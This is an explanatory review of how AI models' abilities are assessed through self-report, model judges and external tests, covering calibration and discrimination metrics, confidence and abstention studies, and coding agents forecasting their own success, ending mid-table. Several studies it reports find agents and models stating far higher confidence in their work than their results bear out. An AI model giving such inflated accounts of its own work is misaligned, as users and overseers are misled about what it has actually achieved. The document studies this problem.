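# Self-Report, Peer-Model Judgment and External Testing as Evidence of an AI Model's Abilities

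## Three ways to find out what a model can do

A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce text in reply to a prompt. Companies offer these models as assistants that answer questions and as agents that use tools to work through long tasks, such as fixing bugs in a software project. To find out what a model can do, an evaluator can ask the model, ask a different model, or give the model a task and check the result.

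*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes a model's attempt to repair a software fault in Open Library, an online book catalogue whose search results left out one kind of identifier. An agent proposed a patch (a change to the code) that added a single line. A second copy of the same model read the patch and put the chance that it was correct at 85%. Another copy, instructed to look for bugs, put it at 25% and pointed out that a later step in the program would still drop the identifier. A model from a different company could also have judged the patch. The tests that came with the task ran the changed program and showed that the patch failed.

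### The sources and their forms

Self-report covers whatever a model says about its own abilities, its chance of success on a task, or the work it has done. The loosest form is a general description, such as a statement that the model handles Python well and older languages badly, which no single result can confirm or refute. A forecast is more exact. Before starting a particular task, the model gives the probability that it will solve it. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, collected forecasts on 1,140 short Python tasks by sending each model one prompt for the probability and a separate prompt for the solution. They had to switch off the hidden reasoning that some models carry out before replying, because a model could have used it to solve the task and then reported on an answer it had already found.

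Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, describe several ways to assess a model's confidence in an answer after it has responded. The evaluator can ask for a percentage, read hedging and refusals as signs of doubt, or use the probabilities the model assigned to its tokens, the word fragments that make up its answer. The token method multiplies these probabilities and, for an answer of T tokens, often takes the T-th root so that a long answer does not look doubtful merely because it is long. A model's token probabilities may be accurate while its stated percentages are far off, or the reverse. Of the two, only the stated percentage is strictly a report by the model; the evaluator measures the token probabilities.

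Users of coding agents mostly see self-report in notes about finished work, such as a note that the agent found the cause of a bug, changed two files and ran the tests. Users can confirm some of this with a log of the agent's actions. A statement that the bug is fixed implies close to 100% confidence, even without a number.

The reviewers in the Open Library case were fresh copies of the model that wrote the patch. Kaddour and colleagues used copies so they could vary the reviewer's information while holding its ability fixed. A fresh copy has no memory of writing the patch, but it has had the same training and probably has the same blind spots, so its verdict belongs with self-report.

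Peer-model judgment is one model's assessment of another. Most often the peer grades work by giving it a mark, picking the better of two answers, or declaring a patch correct or incorrect. Researchers call a model in this role a model judge, or "LLM-as-a-judge". Kaddour and colleagues, for example, had GPT-5.2-Codex and Gemini 3 Pro review each other's patches. A peer can also forecast whether the other model will succeed, based on the task and perhaps a record of earlier results. This forecast can be compared directly with the other model's forecast of its own success. For grades, researchers more often measure agreement with human experts, using statistics such as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement.

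External testing means setting a model tasks and scoring the results by a standard independent of the model's own opinion. For software repair, the usual procedure comes from SWE-bench, a collection of real faults from open-source Python projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the procedure. The model receives a fault report and the code from before the human repair, but does not see the tests. Some tests fail on the faulty code and should pass once the fault is fixed. Others already pass and must still pass after the repair, which catches repairs that break something else. The model earns credit only if every test passes. When no such mechanical check exists and a model judge scores the results, the evaluation combines external testing with peer judgment.

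It also matters who runs the test. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes testing by the developer's own staff, research by outsiders given access by the developer, and audits by independent bodies that judge whether a model is safe to release. Shevlane and colleagues consider in-house staff irreplaceable because they know the model's design and have deeper access than the ordinary interface allows. However, these staff work for the company that wants to sell the model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda from a conference of more than 100 participants, describes third-party testing as an emerging pillar of risk management in a still immature field.

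### Ability and propensity

Ability is what a model can do at its best, and propensity is what it tends to do. Shevlane and colleagues organize their scheme around this distinction, with one set of tests for whether a model could cause extreme harm and another for whether it would be likely to.

*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) expresses the difference between ability and propensity mathematically. It starts from item response theory, which comes from educational testing and gives the chance that a test taker of ability θ solves a task of difficulty b as σ(a(θ − b)), where σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and a sets its steepness. The chance is one half when ability equals difficulty, and more ability never lowers it. With a propensity, too much and too little can both cause failure. The paper's formula for propensities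 therefore multiplies a rising curve by a falling one, so that success is likely only when the propensity lies within a certain band. One example is a system with a bias toward red that must pick the fuller of two pots of money. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue pot $200, a system with a slight bias still chooses correctly. If the blue pot holds $101, the same bias leads to the wrong choice, even if the system can easily compare the two sums.

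A repair agent can fail in this way too, for instance by stopping early on a fault that it could have fixed, and the evaluator sees only the failure. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) separates competence, which is having a capability, from performance, which is displaying it successfully. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) draws on an analysis by the philosophers Harding and Sharadin, in which a model has a capability if it succeeds whenever its output is best described as directed at the task. If that is right, a failure counts against ability only when the model was attempting the task.

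Passing a sound test shows that a model has the ability, but failing one may mean that the model lacks it, that the model did not attempt the task, or that the evaluator's elicitation (the prompts, tools, training and computing budget) was too weak to bring the ability out. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic research on AI capabilities, treats a capability claim that omits the elicitation as a claim about one testing configuration. It cites work by the evaluation organization METR in which changing the elicitation made much more difference on certain agentic tasks than changing the model version. The Singapore Consensus recommends that evaluators report the elicitation procedure, the success criteria and the system version.

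Forecasts have the same limitation. Kaddour and colleagues define the quantity they study as the probability that an agent running on a given model succeeds at a given task, conditional on the information available when the evaluator asks. This probability applies to one set-up. Forecasts of 30% with a short time limit and 80% with a long one do not necessarily contradict each other, and a fair check of either must use the time limit it was made for.

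### Calibration and discrimination

A single outcome cannot show whether a probability was right, because a task given a 70% chance of success can still fail. Researchers therefore compare many forecasts with their outcomes. Suppose three models, A, B and C, attempt the same ten repair tasks and all solve the same six. The base rate, the share of tasks solved, is 60% for each model. They differ only in the probabilities they state beforehand.

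| Task | Outcome | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | solved | 60% | 90% | 80% |
| 2 | solved | 60% | 90% | 80% |
| 3 | solved | 60% | 90% | 80% |
| 4 | solved | 60% | 90% | 80% |
| 5 | failed | 60% | 80% | 80% |
| 6 | solved | 60% | 90% | 40% |
| 7 | solved | 60% | 90% | 40% |
| 8 | failed | 60% | 80% | 40% |
| 9 | failed | 60% | 80% | 40% |
| 10 | failed | 60% | 80% | 40% |
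| Average | 60% solved | 60% | 86% | 60% |
| Expected calibration error | | 0 | 0.38 | 0 |
| Brier score | | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| AUROC | | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.71 |

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match actual frequencies. Model A gives every repair a 60% chance of success and succeeds six times in ten, so it is perfectly calibrated, but its forecasts don't help in deciding which repairs to trust. Discrimination is the ability to tell successes from failures. Model B discriminates perfectly, because every repair it rates at 90% succeeds and every repair it rates at 80% fails. But it is poorly calibrated, with an overconfidence (average stated probability minus success rate) of 26 percentage points.

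Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the forecasts into bins of similar probability, takes the gap in each bin between the average forecast and the share solved, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of tasks:

ECE = Σ (tasks in bin ÷ all tasks) × |share solved − average forecast|

Model B's six 90% forecasts are off by 0.10 and its four 80% forecasts are off by 0.80, so its ECE is (6 × 0.10 + 4 × 0.80) ÷ 10 = 0.38. With a single bin for everything from 80% to 100%, the same data would give 0.86 − 0.60 = 0.26. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense warn that ECE is sensitive to the choice of bins. They also note that a model can push its ECE toward zero by always stating its overall success rate, as Model A does.

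The Brier score is the average of (p − y)², where p is the forecast and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Lower is better. Model B scores worse than Model A in spite of its flawless ranking, because each failure at 80% costs 0.64. The score thus responds to both properties, and a standard decomposition, used by Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, pulls them apart:

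Brier score = calibration error − resolution + base rate × (1 − base rate)

Calibration error here is the weighted average of the squared gaps. Resolution measures how far each bin's success rate is from the overall rate. The last term is 0.24 for all three models. Model A has zero calibration error and zero resolution, so it scores 0.24. Model C also has zero calibration error, but its resolution of 0.04 lowers its score to 0.20. Any model that scores above 0.24 would have done better by predicting the base rate for all ten tasks.

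AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination alone. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) defines it as the share of pairs of one success and one failure in which the success had the higher probability, with ties counting as half. Ten tasks with six successes and four failures make 24 pairs. Model A ties on all of them and scores 0.5, the level of chance. Model B ranks all 24 correctly and scores 1. Model C ranks 12 correctly, ties on 10 and gets 2 wrong, so it scores (12 + 5) ÷ 24, or 0.71.

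AUROC depends only on the order of the forecasts, so subtracting 20 points from each of Model B's forecasts would leave its AUROC at 1. This means AUROC also works on ratings that are not probabilities. Bhattacharyya and colleagues had twelve models rate their own effort and ability from 1 to 10 after each task, and reversed the effort scale so that low effort predicted success. These ratings often separated right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence did.

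Researchers disagree about whether calibration or discrimination deserves more attention. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less useful than calibration in deployment, where a person or a program has to act on the number. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, want evaluators to put discrimination first. Discrimination matters more wherever past results exist. Anyone with Model B's record can learn to read 90% as a success and 80% as a failure, but no relabeling of Model A's constant 60% can separate the good repairs from the bad ones. Calibration matters more when there is no record, because a user who accepted every repair rated above 75% would take all ten from Model B, including the four bad ones.

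When a model's discrimination is middling, filtering out its errors also discards many correct answers. A user who accepts only Model C's 80% repairs cuts the failure rate from 40% to 20% but loses two of the six good repairs. In the studies that Yona and colleagues reviewed, AUROC on factual questions mostly fell between 0.70 and 0.85. They simulated a well-calibrated model with an AUROC of 0.71 and found that lowering its error rate from 25% to 5% meant discarding 52% of its correct answers. The share discarded was still about 28% at an AUROC of 0.85 and fell below 5% only from 0.95 upward. Developers seldom publish the figures needed for this calculation. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense examined the public reports on nine recent models and found dozens of test scores but no measure of calibration in any of them.

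### The test as ground truth

All of these measures depend on recorded outcomes, which in most studies come from a test. Barkan and colleagues used the tests in BigCodeBench and SWE-bench Verified, and Kaddour and colleagues used those in SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified. Studies of model judges do much the same when they check grades against known answers. An error in the test then looks like an error in the self-report or the grade.

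One wrong entry in ten can change the results for all three models. Suppose the tests for task 5 had rejected a correct patch, so that each model had really solved seven repairs. Model A, which looked perfectly calibrated, would then be underconfident by 10 points. Model B's overconfidence would shrink from 26 points to 16, and its AUROC would fall from 1 to 0.93, while Model C's AUROC would rise from 0.71 to 0.86.

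Actual error rates may be higher than that. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro tasks are broken, some because their tests reject correct repairs and some because they pass incomplete ones. This affects the main result of Kaddour and colleagues. On 100 of these tasks, reviewers running on GPT-5.2-Codex gave patches by the same model an average 73% chance of being correct, and the tests accepted 35%. In the case most favorable to the model, 30 of the 100 tasks were broken and all 30 rejected a correct patch. The true success rate would then be 65%, still below 73%. For Gemini 3 Pro, the same assumption raises the rate from 22% to 52%, against a stated 77%. For Claude Opus 4.5, it raises the rate from 27% to 57%, against a stated 61%, so the tests could in principle account for nearly all of that gap. The real distortion must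 be smaller, since some broken tasks accept incomplete repairs. Broken tasks are therefore unlikely to account for all of the overconfidence, but they leave its size very uncertain.

Model judgment can also expose a bad test. OpenAI found many of the broken tasks by having agents read the instructions, the tests and models' earlier attempts. Experienced engineers then reviewed what the agents had flagged. When a model reports success but the test records a failure, the test may be wrong and is worth checking.

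## Experiments on whether models know which questions they can answer

Most experiments on self-report avoid the problem with software tests by using short questions with one accepted answer, such as trivia, school mathematics and multiple-choice science. They differ mainly in how they measure the model's confidence, and the choice of method can change how well the same model appears to know its own abilities.

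### Reading confidence in a single answer

Suppose an evaluator asks a model who the third president of the United States was, and the model answers James Monroe instead of Thomas Jefferson. The easiest measure of confidence to obtain is the probability the model gave to its answer. If the question lists lettered options, the evaluator needs the probability of only one token, the letter.

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) describes two measures of whether a model knows an answer. For P(True), the evaluator shows the model a question and the model's proposed answer, asks whether the answer is true or false, and records the probability the model assigns to "true". For P(IK), short for "I know", the model sees only the question, and an extra output trained for the purpose gives the probability that it would answer correctly. If the model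 states a percentage instead, that is a verbal counterpart of P(IK) when given before the answer and of P(True) when given after it.

The evaluator can also ask the same question several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and count how often the answers agree. If Monroe comes up in two tries out of five, confidence in Monroe is 40%. A refinement called semantic entropy groups answers that mean the same thing, then measures how widely the answers spread across the groups. Agreement only shows consistency, so a model that has learned a common misconception may repeat it every time.

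In some experiments, researchers infer a model's confidence from whether it answers a question, passes on it, or hands it to someone else, instead of asking for a rating. The choice depends on both how confident the model is and how much confidence it requires before answering, so a problem with either can lead to a bad choice.

### The experiments of 2022

Kadavath and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, tested models of four sizes, from 800 million to 52 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training). The models had been trained only to continue text, not to act as assistants. On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the probabilities that the largest model assigned to the letters closely matched how often those options were correct. Calibration improved with model size and with worked examples in the prompt, but it also depended on the question format. Replacing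 the last option with "none of the above" lowered both accuracy and calibration, and even the largest model chose that option too rarely.

Without examples in the prompt, P(True), the probability a model gives that a proposed answer is correct, was poorly calibrated and usually near 50%. With twenty examples it became reasonably calibrated, and answers that the largest model rated above 50% were right far more often than its answers in general. Showing the model five of its own attempts before it judged one of them improved its judgments further, though less for programs and worked mathematics than for short answers. Models of every size were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the answers came from a smaller model. Kadavath and colleagues suggest that a model's own answers may be close to the limit of its ability to tell valid answers from invalid ones.

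Each model answered every trivia question 30 times to produce the training targets for P(IK). If 20 of the 30 answers were right, the target was two thirds, and the model learned to predict that share from the question alone. The table gives results for the largest model, first with training on trivia only and then with training on every kind of task listed except the word problems.

| Task | Trained on trivia: AUROC | Trained on trivia: Brier | Trained on four tasks: AUROC | Trained on four tasks: Brier |
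|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.151 | 0.873 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.194 | 0.987 | 0.042 |
| Missing last word of a passage | 0.606 | 0.431 | 0.853 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.164 | 0.881 | 0.109 |
| Mathematical word problems | 0.624 | 0.200 | 0.752 | 0.121 |

After training on trivia alone, the model still ranked arithmetic problems very well, but its probabilities were much less reliable on new tasks. It gave low probabilities on almost all the missing-word questions, where its Brier score of 0.431 was far worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always giving 50%. P(IK) responded to information in the prompt. When asked which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, the model gave itself an 18% chance of knowing the answer. The figure rose to 78% when the prompt included a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame. P(IK) may partly reflect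 how hard a question is for any model, and only a comparison between models can separate this from self-knowledge.

### Post-training and the models of 2025 and 2026

Companies turn a text-continuing model into an assistant through further training, known as post-training. One common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), rewards replies that people prefer. Kadavath and colleagues found that the token probabilities of their RLHF models were badly calibrated, because such training concentrates probability on the replies that earn the most reward. They corrected most of this miscalibration by dividing the model's raw scores by a constant, the temperature, before converting them to probabilities, which makes the probabilities less extreme. With two options, their temperature of 2.5 turns 99% into about 86%. Using the same constant for every question adds no information about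 which answers are right, so that information must have survived the training. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, needed a temperature of 4.1 for OpenAI's GPT-4o. After the correction, its expected calibration error on four-option factual questions was 0.046, with an AUROC of 0.90.

Models that reason at length before answering are harder to correct. Rodriguez and Rohrbach (2026) explain why in *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning*, drawing on work by Nakkiran and colleagues. Once a model has written out its reasoning, the probability of the final answer mostly reflects whether the answer follows from that reasoning, so a model that has reasoned its way to a wrong answer can give it a probability near 100%. Many companies also withhold token probabilities, so recent studies often rely on the confidence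 percentages that models state.

Current models' Brier scores (lower is better) range from 0.103 for Claude Opus 4.6 to 0.367 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a small private set of multiple-choice questions. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question. The Gemini model's stated confidence clustered near 25% or between 80% and 100%. Some of the difference in scores may come from accuracy, since a model that gets nearly everything right can score well by always stating high confidence. Two models beat the human tester, but one person is a weak basis for comparison. Larger models and those using more reasoning effort were generally better calibrated, but newer models were not always better.

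*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of models that answer questions as agents, found a large gap between GPT-5.6 Sol's confidence and its accuracy. The model stated at least 90% confidence for almost every answer, with an average of about 98%, but only about 82% of those answers were right. The result hardly changed when the evidence was buried: the model stated confidence below 90% for only five of 123 answers, one of which was right. These lower ratings may well have been informative, but they were too rare to identify many errors. Claude Fable 5 used a wider range of confidence levels and was close to calibrated with clean evidence and mildly overconfident with buried evidence.

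### Asking a different question

Other self-ratings may be more useful than a percentage. Bhattacharyya and colleagues had models rate their effort, ability, confidence and four other things, such as how pleasant the task was. The ratings covered 38 tasks in eight domains, including coding, science and the understanding of other people. On average, a model's best rating had an AUROC 7 to 10 points higher than confidence. That overstates the gain a user could expect, because the researchers identified the best rating after seeing the results. Effort was most often the best predictor on tasks that need reasoning, while ability and confidence did better on recall. Pleasantness and similar ratings added little.

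Mixing many tasks also makes the ranking easier. A model can get a high AUROC by rating every chess puzzle as laborious and every reading question as easy, without distinguishing one puzzle from another. To check for this, Bhattacharyya and colleagues adjusted for difficulty ratings from an outside source. The competence ratings kept most of their predictive value.

In another experiment, models reflected before answering and could abstain where they expected to fail. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 28.2% of the hard questions right when it had to answer them all. When it could abstain, its accuracy on the questions it answered was 35.2% after reflection on confidence and 39.4% after reflection on effort. Gemini 3.0 Flash's accuracy rose only from 52.4% to 53.0% after reflection on effort. Its advance ratings helped predict failure, but it seldom acted on them.

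Asking a model to check its own answer also gives mixed results. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (Phalod, 2026) compared a P(True)-style check with token probabilities in five open models of 1.1 to 8 billion parameters. On ARC-Challenge, a set of hard school science questions, the check gave Qwen-7B an AUROC of 0.886, compared with 0.753 for unadjusted token probabilities and 0.555, barely above chance, for token probabilities adjusted for length. Much of the check's apparent gain over the adjusted probabilities therefore came from a weak comparison. On TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions, the unadjusted probabilities did better than the check, at 0.742 against 0.667, and they need no second prompt. The smallest model, TinyLlama, scored 0.363 on TruthfulQA with the check, so it tended to give its wrong answers more confidence than its right ones.

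### Confidence inferred from choices

Kumaran and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, let models decline to answer questions to test whether a model's confidence influences what it does or is only a by-product. GPT-4o first answered 1,000 four-option questions and got 63.7% right. When the researchers added an option to abstain, it abstained on 56.6% of them. Its token probabilities from the first round predicted these abstentions much better than the questions' general difficulty or wording did. At a first-round confidence of about 77%, it was equally likely to answer and to abstain. Although it declined more than half the questions, its accuracy on the rest rose only to 69.1%. The token probabilities, with an AUROC of 0.90, could have supported a much better selection of questions to answer.

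To test for a causal effect, the researchers used Gemma 3 27B, an open model whose internal activity they could alter. They calculated the difference between its average activity on correct answers given with high confidence and on correct answers given with low confidence. As the model processed new questions, they added this difference to raise its confidence or subtracted it to lower it. The model abstained on 66.5% of questions under the strongest push toward low confidence and 7.0% under the strongest push toward high confidence. Accuracy on answered questions changed far less, from 59.2% to 53.7%. However, the researchers had sorted the examples by the gap between the model's probability for its best answer and its probability for abstaining, so the signal they added may partly represent a tendency to abstain.

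In all four models the researchers analyzed, stated confidence separated right from wrong answers less well than token probabilities did. It still helped predict abstention after they accounted for token probabilities, so stated confidence can help predict a model's behavior even when it is a poor guide to the model's accuracy. GPT-4o did not apply numerical rules literally. When told to answer only if its confidence was above about 46%, it abstained half the time on questions where its confidence was 80%.

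*Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) uses no self-reports, because a model trained on human writing can produce convincing statements of doubt from memory. It instead adapts experiments in which animals may opt out of a difficult trial. In the Delegate Game, a model sees how a teammate did on earlier questions, then decides whether to answer each new question or leave it to the teammate. The aim is for the team to get as many right as possible. Ackerman compared these decisions with the model's results on the same questions in an earlier test, after removing the influence of visible features such as topic and length. The remaining correlation, which would be 1 for perfect self-knowledge, never exceeded 0.3 across 17 models and four sets of questions. The correlation reached almost 0.5 when Ackerman replaced the model's earlier results with the spread of its token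 probabilities in that test. More recent models generally did better.

Many models followed misleading cues. Several, for example, delegated questions with numerical answers more often, although they were better than average at them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the only model whose team did better than the stronger of the two players alone, by 5.4 points on one set of questions and 8.6 on another. Some models hardly ever delegated, even to a teammate who had been right every time, which reflects their propensity to delegate more than their self-knowledge. An interim report on the same games, *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, found that GPT-4.1 answered too often and Grok 3 delegated too often. The general pattern was the same when the models had no teammate and could pass instead.

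Ackerman's Second Chance Game tests whether a model can anticipate its own answer. The prompt repeats a question from the earlier test, tells the model that its answer was wrong without showing it, and asks for a different one. A model that can work out what it said before should avoid repeating it. Because any new wording changes some answers, Ackerman subtracted the rate of change under a neutral prompt, which said only that the response had been lost. Even the best models changed their answers about half as often as they should have. For most of them, the changes could have a simpler explanation, such as the prompt making their answers more random. GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini were the only models to pass every check on both sets of questions.

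### Training a model to assess itself

Prompting can only draw on the self-knowledge a model already has. Training can add to it, but may also change the ability the model is supposed to assess. Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) designed the experiments in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* around this problem. They trained six open models, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, to decide before answering whether to solve a question or delegate it.

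Each model first attempted every question five times. The researchers labeled a mathematics question solvable if at least one attempt was right, and a multiple-choice science question solvable if at least three were, because guesses succeed more often on multiple-choice questions. They then used these labels in two kinds of training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to reproduce either the label alone or a written rationale followed by the label. In reinforcement learning, the model wrote its own rationale and decision, and received a reward of +1 if the decision matched the label and −1 if it did not.

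Suppose a model could solve 80 of 100 questions before training and only 10 afterward. If it still claims it can solve the original 80, its claims match the pre-training labels perfectly but are wrong for at least 70 questions. Yang and colleagues therefore had every trained model attempt the questions again and scored its decisions against the new results.

Fine-tuning on bare labels did destroy most of the models' ability, leaving on average 33.7% of their original performance in mathematics and 19.9% in science. Fine-tuning with rationales preserved between 83% and 91% on average, and reinforcement learning preserved about 100%. Reinforcement learning also usually gave the best decisions. The main measure was macro-F1, which has a maximum of 1 and gives "solve" and "delegate" decisions equal weight even if one is much rarer. For Qwen3-4B in mathematics, reinforcement learning raised macro-F1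 from 0.51 to 0.80, while fine-tuning with rationales raised it to about 0.65.

The same model could get the overall rate about right and still misjudge many individual questions. After fine-tuning on rationales from a stronger model, it chose to solve 82.4% of the mathematics questions and could solve 81.8%. But only 79.0% of its individual decisions were right, fewer than if it had chosen to solve every question. With reinforcement learning, 87.8% of its decisions were right.

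Part of this skill is recognizing kinds of questions. The mathematics set combined school problems with competition problems from two harder sources, and when Yang and colleagues shuffled the decisions among questions from the same source, macro-F1 fell by only 3 to 10 points. Measuring agreement among five answers from the untrained Qwen3-4B worked almost as well as training, with a score of 0.78, but it required five complete solutions, while the trained model needed about 151 tokens to decide. Models trained only on mathematics or science also made clearly better decisions on Python problems, with macro-F1 for the smallest model rising from 0.36 to as much as 0.64.

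Other researchers train models to state a probability. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, found that ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards only correct answers, damages calibration. They added a Brier penalty:

reward = y − (q − y)²

Here y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated probability. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is highest when q equals p, where it is p − p(1 − p) = p². The model therefore gains nothing by exaggerating its confidence, and because p² rises with p, it still does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. In the paper's tests, training with this reward improved calibration on both familiar and new kinds of questions, while accuracy stayed about the same.

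Rodriguez and Rohrbach argue that rewards like the one Damani and colleagues used push a model's stated percentages toward 0 and 100, with too little difference among the high ones. They measured the share of questions a model can answer while keeping errors among those answers to 5%. On mathematics questions, the share was 0.8% with the reward of Damani and colleagues and 42.4% with a new reward that compares each percentage with a cutoff computed from the model's other answers. A model that gives many answers the same percentage can score very low on this measure. For example, a model that states 100% for half its answers scores zero if 6% of those are wrong and its lower-rated answers are no more accurate. A separate classifier, trained to judge the answers, reached 33.6%. Damani and colleagues had found their own method better than such classifiers, so the ranking of methods depends heavily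 on the measure.

### From short questions to longer work

All these methods attach a confidence to one answer, and most of them become harder to apply as answers get longer. Two correct fixes for the same software bug may share almost no code, so measuring agreement requires judging whether they do the same thing. The probability of the last token in a long solution is little help in detecting an error near the beginning. Even in the studies of short questions, the results weaken as tasks need more steps. Bhattacharyya and colleagues found failures of recall easier to predict than failures of multi-step reasoning, and Phalod explicitly limits his conclusions to multiple-choice questions.

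Small errors in confidence can also compound over many steps. Suppose a task has 20 independent steps, all of which must succeed, and a model succeeds at each step 98% of the time but estimates its chance at 99%. That one-point gap would be hard to detect on short questions. Over the whole task, the model's estimates would imply an 82% chance of success, but its actual chance would be 67%.

Real agents do not fit this calculation exactly, because they can notice a mistake and go back. They also learn as they work. An agent making a forecast at the start has not seen most of the files it will have to change, but later it may have test results. P(IK) rose when a relevant article appeared in the prompt, so an agent's confidence might likewise improve with evidence from its own work. Experiments in which agents forecast their success on whole tasks could test this.

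## Experiments on agents that forecast their own success

Agents' forecasts of their own success mostly did not improve as the agents worked, according to the two studies that tested this most directly. Almost every model predicted a much higher success rate than it achieved.

### Forecasts and paid contracts

Barkan and colleagues first had models predict whether they would succeed at each of the 1,140 short Python tasks before attempting it. The prompt warned that failing a task after predicting success would be a very serious mistake. All the Llama, GPT and Claude models still overestimated their success rate, though most were better than chance at ranking tasks they could solve above tasks they couldn't. More capable Claude models were less overconfident and seemed to rank the tasks better. The Llama and GPT models showed no such trend, but several of them ranked the tasks better than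 most Claude models did.

In a second experiment, the forecasts had consequences. Each model was offered nine programming contracts in a row. A correct program earned $1, an incorrect one cost $1, and declining cost nothing. The results of earlier contracts stayed in the prompt, and the instructions told the model to treat any failure as a sign of overconfidence.

To build the offers, Barkan and colleagues took 271 tasks that every model had solved and 193 that every model had failed. They listed all 512 possible orders of solvable and unsolvable tasks over nine places, then drew a task at random for each place. Half the offers at each place were therefore solvable, regardless of which tasks came before. A model's record could indicate that it failed about half the time, but not whether it could solve the next task. Accepting or declining every offer would earn nothing on average, while predicting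 success perfectly would earn 50 cents per offer. Leaving out the tasks that only some models solved probably made good and bad offers easier to tell apart.

The models' decisions followed from their forecasts. For each level of winnings, Barkan and colleagues looked for a cutoff above which a model accepted contracts and below which it declined them, and these cutoffs predicted nearly all the decisions. A contractor who cares only about average profit would use a cutoff of 50%, because a contract with a chance p of success is worth p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 dollars. The models were more cautious than that. At the cutoff, accepting and declining are equally attractive, so

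p × u(w + 1) + (1 − p) × u(w − 1) = u(w)

where w is the model's winnings and u(w) is the value its choices imply for them. With a cutoff of 70%, for example, losing a dollar matters 0.7 ÷ 0.3, or 2.3, times as much as gaining one. For every model, the implied values rose with winnings, as they should for a rational agent that prefers more money to less.

This is an undemanding test of rationality, since each model stated its probability and its decision in the same line, but it does show that the fault lies in the probabilities and not in the decisions based on them. A model that gives itself an 80% chance on contracts it can complete half the time accepts them expecting to earn 60 cents each, but on average it earns nothing.

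Some models, notably the Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5, earned much more as they gained experience. Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half its offers by the fifth contract, and its profits rose although its AUROC did not. The arithmetic of the contracts explains how:

average profit = ½ × (share of solvable contracts accepted) − ½ × (share of unsolvable contracts accepted)

Suppose a model accepts 90% of the solvable contracts and 80% of the unsolvable ones, which earns it 5 cents per offer. With a stricter cutoff on the same forecasts, it might accept 65% of the solvable contracts and 35% of the unsolvable ones, and earn 15 cents. It would turn down many contracts it could have completed but avoid even more failures, without ranking the contracts any differently. Caution amplified this effect in the experiment, because a small drop in stated confidence pushed many contracts below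 the cutoff. After eight contracts, every model's average forecast was still above 50%.

GPT-4.1 hardly changed its forecasts or its decisions, and its profit stayed near zero. In a companion post, *Do LLMs know what they're capable of?* (2025), Barkan and colleagues calculated how much someone else could earn by using its forecasts. Someone who took them at face value would accept every contract and make no profit, while someone who used the best cutoff would earn about 10 cents per contract. Adjusting the cutoff raises profit only when solvable and unsolvable contracts are fairly evenly mixed. If 90% were solvable, accepting every contract would already earn 80 cents per contract, and the model's weak ability to tell the two kinds apart could add little.

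The third experiment used 499 software repairs from SWE-bench Verified. Ten models could make up to 70 tool calls per repair, such as running a command. They forecast their success after each call and again after submitting the patch. Only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident as it worked, while the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident. The Claude Sonnet models' AUROC rose at first because they quickly gained confidence on the repairs they would complete. It then fell below its starting point as their confidence slowly rose on the other repairs too. For several of them, AUROC recovered when they were asked to reflect on the submitted patch. For four of the ten models, all from OpenAI, the final AUROC was significantly higher than the AUROC after the first call. Models that reasoned at length before acting did no better than the rest.

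### Forecasts before, during and after a repair

Kaddour and colleagues had fresh copies of the working model forecast its success, and varied what each copy could see. Before a repair, a copy could read the fault report and the project's files but could not run or change any code. During the repair, a copy read the record of the agent's work at 25%, 50% and 75% of its steps. Afterward, one copy reviewed the finished patch in the ordinary way, and another was told to search for bugs before giving a probability. The table shows the results for the 100 SWE-bench Pro tasks, with 95% intervals for AUROC where the paper gives them.

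| Model and success rate | Forecast | Average confidence | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex, 35% | Before the work | 70% | 0.35 | 0.62 (0.50–0.75) |
| | Ordinary review | 73% | 0.42 | 0.58 (0.46–0.70) |
| | Search for bugs | 61% | 0.30 | 0.55 (0.42–0.68) |
| Gemini 3 Pro, 22% | Before the work | 99% | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| | Ordinary review | 77% | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| | Search for bugs | 62% | 0.53 | 0.57 (0.43–0.70) |
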